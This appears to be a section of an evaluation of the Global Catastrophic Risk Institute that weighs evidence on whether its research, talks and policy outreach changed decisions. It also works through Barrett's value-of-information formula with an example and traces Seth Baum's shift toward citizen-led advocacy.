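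Outside academic work, people mainly repeat the headline count. In 2024, Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* gave the four-year-old figure of 72 projects in 37 countries. The Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, used the same figure in a submission to the United Nations. That submission, which the UN hosts on its website, is the closest either survey is known to have come to official use. No document written by the UN or a government is known to cite either edition.

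## Evidence on whether GCRI's research changed decisions

Even an inexpensive paper does no good unless somebody acts on it. Research has counterfactual impact only if a decision would have gone differently without it, which is easy to confuse with being published, being cited by other authors, or getting a hearing from officials.

As part of GCRI's work on asteroids, Baum published a paper in *Risk Analysis* in 2019 on whether to use nuclear explosives to deflect them. The explosives could prevent a collision, but a program to build them might make nuclear war more likely. Publication suggests that the journal's reviewers thought the analysis was sound, and a citation would show that another author had noticed it. Baum also spoke about the problem at a planetary defense conference that year, so people who work on asteroids had a chance to hear the argument. None of this shows whether a space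 agency changed its plans.

### Publication and citation

GCRI has published a lot. Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists more than 40 journal articles since 2013, nearly all of them peer-reviewed. The paper on the long-term trajectories of civilization won an award from the journal *Foresight*, and one on nuclear deterrence was a finalist for a prize in *Contemporary Security Policy*. The citation count ranked GCRI second among non-technical AI safety groups. These are outside judgements, but they come from academics and concern the quality of the research rather than its effect on decisions.

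Citations in government documents would be stronger evidence, because they would link the research more closely to a decision. No such citations are known for the AGI surveys. GCRI's 2018 and 2019 annual reports mention none for its other work, but only a systematic search of government documents could establish whether any exist.

### Access to officials

In a 2015 question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, a reader asked for GCRI's single most impressive achievement. Baum (2015) said he was proudest of its high-level contacts, especially on nuclear weapons, since research "isn't worth much unless the ideas actually go places". He had been getting to know diplomats and activists at the United Nations, and thought much of the best work happened in private conversations. His answer did not name a decision that GCRI's research had changed.

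GCRI's *Speaking Engagements* and Baum's CV give the details of his more official audiences.

| Date | Event | Baum's subject | Host of the event or session |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Private meeting of experts from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | Nuclear winter and safer deterrence | US Mission to the UN |
| May 2014 | Preparatory meeting for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review | Accidental war between the US and Russia | People for Nuclear Disarmament |
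| December 2014 | Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons | The risk of nuclear war | Austrian foreign ministry |
| May 2015 | Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference | Nuclear winter | People for Nuclear Disarmament |
| December 2021 | Workshop on anticipating rare events | Obstacles to dealing with rare events | US National Academies |
| July 2022 | Technical meeting on asteroid impacts | Global and long-term effects | NASA's Planetary Defense Coordination Office |

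It was unusual for such a small institute to get a private meeting like the one in 2014. But People for Nuclear Disarmament, a campaign group, ran the sessions at both treaty meetings, so Baum's place on those programs does not mean governments had asked for his advice. A list of talks also doesn't show what anyone in the audience did afterwards.

There is better evidence that officials at the Department of Homeland Security wanted GCRI's research, because the department paid for it. Baum's CV lists four grants from the department between 2013 and 2016, totaling $185,000. Three of them funded successive stages of one project on catastrophic risks from emerging technologies, so someone in the department presumably thought the first stage worth continuing. GCRI may have had a sympathetic audience there. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), Baum mentioned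 a colleague who had championed the issue of global catastrophic risks inside the department before retiring. But the grants don't show that the research changed any security policy.

GCRI also advises people who want to work on catastrophic risk. Its 2019 program reached more than 50 people and led to 27 introductions. *2024 Annual Report* (Baum, 2024) lists conversations with 23 people and 16 introductions that year. Advice like this could change someone's career, and an introduction could matter more than a paper. But these figures only count contacts, and they come from GCRI. The main outside support is the comment on Larks's 2017 review that praised Baum for putting researchers in touch with specialists.

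### GCRI's claims of influence

GCRI's strongest claim of influence concerns its work with the US Congress. According to its *2018 Annual Report* (2018), GCRI staff took part in many discussions about AI and national security with senior congressional staff and other policy insiders. GCRI wrote that these discussions had a "tangible impact" on the policy conversation by raising concern about AI's unintended harms. It later brought in Jared Brown, formerly of the Congressional Research Service, as an adviser, mainly to help with outreach to the US government.

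A change in a conversation is hard to check. GCRI named no bill, budget or hearing that turned out differently, and no congressional staff who could confirm its account. Polite interest from staff would not prove that GCRI had influenced them. In a LessWrong discussion, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, one commenter argued that repeated exposure to an idea can help because staff have so many other priorities. Another replied that advocates for those priorities do the same, and that many staffers are "hired for skill at pretending that they're listening".

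Even if the outreach worked, its success may be little evidence that the research changed decisions. In a Forum post about the year's results, *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 updates*, GCRI mentioned six research papers alongside the congressional initiative, then clarified that the two were separate. So any influence in Congress might be a reason to fund GCRI's outreach but not more papers.

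The following year GCRI made a more specific claim. Its *2019 Annual Report* (2019) says it joined conversations about the design of an international panel on AI, which France and Canada had proposed and which became the Global Partnership on AI. GCRI said it made "valuable contributions" because it knew about both AI and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a similar body. This claim at least involves a real institution, so one could compare the institution's plans before and after GCRI's advice. But GCRI did not say what it had recommended or whether the organizers adopted any of it.

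Both accounts come from GCRI documents that also ask for donations. The 2018 report quotes only one outside assessment of GCRI, Larks's remark about its productivity, which is not about influence. Larks did credit Baum's paper on AI arms races with informing Larks's own thinking, which is outside confirmation that GCRI's research affected a donor's views. Larks did not say that the paper changed a particular donation.

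A search of these reports, Baum's CV and the outside reviews found no confirmed case of a decision that GCRI's research changed. The search could have missed some influence, since it was narrow and officials have little reason to announce who persuaded them. GCRI also noted in 2019 that private outreach "cannot be reported in full".

### The case for slow influence

Research can also influence policy over many years and through other people. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, described three routes from analysis to action. The direct route is to show decision-makers the results. It often fails because many people don't share the ethical views that make catastrophes seem so important, or they have political or economic reasons to ignore the findings. The indirect route, "mainstreaming", is to connect a neglected risk to something people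 already care about. For instance, a discussion of jobs lost to automation can lead into the risks of superintelligent AI. On the "very indirect" route, advocates promote an action for its other benefits, such as the health benefits of cycling, and need not mention catastrophe.

Baum and Barrett's main example of direct influence is Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who said that research on nuclear winter had influenced him to act on nuclear weapons. GCRI has no similar statement from a decision-maker crediting its own research. Baum and Barrett acknowledged that Carl Sagan's fame did much to draw attention to the nuclear winter findings. They also argued that risks such as climate change would be scarcely recognized without the researchers who studied them. In such cases, it would be a mistake to look for a single paper that changed a particular vote.

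GCRI's work on food may be its best candidate for this kind of influence. In 2015 Baum described David Denkenberger as a GCRI colleague and praised his idea, developed with Joshua Pearce, of making food from fossil fuels and wood if smoke blocked out the sun. Baum wrote papers with both men on food supply after a catastrophe. Denkenberger later worked on the same problem at ALLFED, which Sempere also reviewed. GCRI may have helped advance the idea, but Denkenberger and Pearce had already published a book on it in 2014 and might have continued without GCRI.

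The slow-influence argument is hard to test because almost any record fits it. An institute whose ideas spread quietly could have the same papers, talks and private meetings as one whose ideas went nowhere. The less direct the influence, the harder it is to detect, since people who take up cycling for their health can't report that research on catastrophe persuaded them.

To make its influence easier to judge, GCRI could record in advance what it hopes a particular official or agency will do, then check later. An outside evaluator could also interview officials in confidence, which would deal with the problem of private conversations. For CSET, Sempere proposed counting how many of its recommendations the government carried out. That would take less work, but it would miss indirect influence and count things the government would have done anyway.

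### What a study is worth

GCRI produced a method for deciding when research is worth its cost. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before making a decision. Analysts usually express that gain in money or another common unit, which means putting a price on lives. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, avoided this because published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. He instead measured cost-effectiveness as the reduction in the yearly probability of catastrophe per dollar.

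Suppose a funder has found the best available way to reduce risk. A study might reveal a better one, so the funder should be willing to pay for the study until its price cancels out the improvement. Setting cost-effectiveness before the study equal to cost-effectiveness after it, with the study's price included, gives Barrett's formula for the most that the research could be worth:

Value = E[ cₛᵇ × (p₀ᵃ − pₛᵃ) / (p₀ᵇ − pₛᵇ) − cₛᵃ ]

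Here p₀ is the yearly probability of catastrophe if nobody does anything new, pₛ is the probability with the most cost-effective option, and cₛ is the cost of that option. The letters b and a mean before and after the research, and E is the average over the research's possible findings.

Suppose a funder can choose between two programs that cost $10 million each (all numbers here are invented). Program A would certainly cut the yearly risk by 4 in a million. Program B has a 25% chance of cutting it by 8 in a million and would otherwise do nothing, so on average it cuts the risk by 2 in a million. Without more information, the funder should choose A.

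Suppose a study could establish for certain whether B works. There is a 25% chance that it does, in which case the funder switches to B and gets twice the risk reduction for the same money. By the formula, that result is worth $10 million × 8/4 − $10 million, or $10 million. If B does not work, the funder stays with A and gains nothing. The study is therefore worth up to 0.25 × $10 million, or $2.5 million.

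If B could cut the risk by at most 3 in a million, the funder would choose A whatever the study found, so even a good study would be worth nothing. The same is true if the funder has already made up its mind. If there is a 50% chance that the funder would ignore the result, the study's value falls by half, to $1.25 million.

The example also shows that cheap research can be worth funding even when it is unlikely to be acted on. In the first version, a study at GCRI's 2021 cost of about $83,000 per work would break even if the funder had just over a 3% chance of acting on it. But that result depends entirely on the invented stakes and on the assumption that the study removes all doubt, which no real study of catastrophic risk does.

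Barrett qualified the rule that research must be able to change the choice, writing that it can have value even when the best option is expected to stay the same, if it is cheap and reduces uncertainty enough. One possible explanation is that better estimates might change how much a funder spends on an option, which is also a decision. The example has a fixed budget, so this gain does not arise there.

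Barrett's illustration compared tracking and deflecting asteroids, at $7.5 billion, with storing a year's food for everyone on Earth, at $1.8 trillion. Counting only asteroids and comets, deflection reduced about 20 times as much risk per dollar. Once he included nuclear war, which stored food would also help people survive, storing food reduced about 2.5 times as much risk per dollar as deflection. Perfect information was worth $400 million in the first case and $2 billion in the second. Barrett called the model "notional", and these values are upper limits for a decision-maker free to pick the most cost-effective option. He pointed out that no single well-funded body has picking that option as its main goal. Agencies, companies and charities make the decisions, with limited budgets and other priorities.

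The audience therefore matters as much as the analysis. GCRI had reached much the same view by the end of 2018, when it wrote that its impact was limited less by its understanding of the risks than by its ability to turn that understanding into action.

### Baum's changing view of who should use the research

Baum returned to the link between analysis and decisions in a 2020 reply to Beard, Rowe and Fox. The three researchers had examined 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (reprinted in 2024). They compared the methods behind these estimates on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness for policy.

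In his reply, Baum argued that the easiest methods tend to give the poorest results, so a better estimate usually takes more work. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the decision, and some decisions don't need a probability at all. His earlier paper with Barrett helps explain why. If storing food would help people survive both a nuclear war and an asteroid impact, it matters less which of the two is more likely. If an action reduces one risk but increases another, as keeping nuclear explosives for use against asteroids might, the choice can depend on how large each risk is. Baum concluded that analysts should design their work to support real decisions, not just as an academic exercise. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, broadly agreed, though they thought the field could easily become more rigorous and more accessible.

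At that stage Baum was mostly thinking of decisions by officials, companies and other people with direct power over the risks. His July 2026 statement is much more critical of that approach. He wrote that he and his colleagues had mostly given politically neutral advice directly to government officials, which in his view "cuts ordinary citizens out of the policy process" and leaves the public too weak to push back when officials make bad choices. He also wrote that his career had, in some respects, contributed to the decline of democracy.

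Baum wrote that he and his colleagues had made "many valuable contributions", though he gave no examples. He was not saying that the advice had failed, and his criticism makes most sense if experts do have some influence. The concern was not entirely new, as he had chaired a conference session on technocracy and democracy in 2012, and by the end of 2022 GCRI was exploring a larger role in public debate.

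His alternative is to help citizens organize and campaign, with experts informing what they campaign for. GCRI's recent work follows this reasoning, starting more than a year before the statement. In April 2025 GCRI published an article by Baum on the decline of public participation and his own "uncomfortable role" in it. Later articles in the series covered government procedure, Americans who feel that the status quo is already a catastrophe, and the political order that might replace neoliberalism. In May 2026 Baum wrote about moneyed interests that block good policy. The June article compared the records of policy campaigns that had much citizen participation and those that had little, and the July article covered how citizens build political power.

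GCRI still does expert analysis. In 2026 it also published commentary on AI and cybersecurity, a symposium on world peace, and a report by Baum and four specialists on how militaries affect catastrophic risk.

It will be at least as hard to find out whether the new approach works. Baum argues that citizen campaigns in the 1980s helped end the Cold War, and that climate advocates succeeded in the 2010s only after they turned from insiders to the grassroots. But his and Barrett's best example of expert influence, Gorbachev's response to research on nuclear winter, also comes from the 1980s. Both accounts could be true, and even historians with far better records than GCRI's would struggle to divide the credit between citizens and experts. Baum also accepts that citizens can campaign for the wrong thing, citing opposition to nuclear power. A donor would therefore need to know both whether GCRI's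 articles helped anyone organize and whether the resulting campaign reduced the risk.
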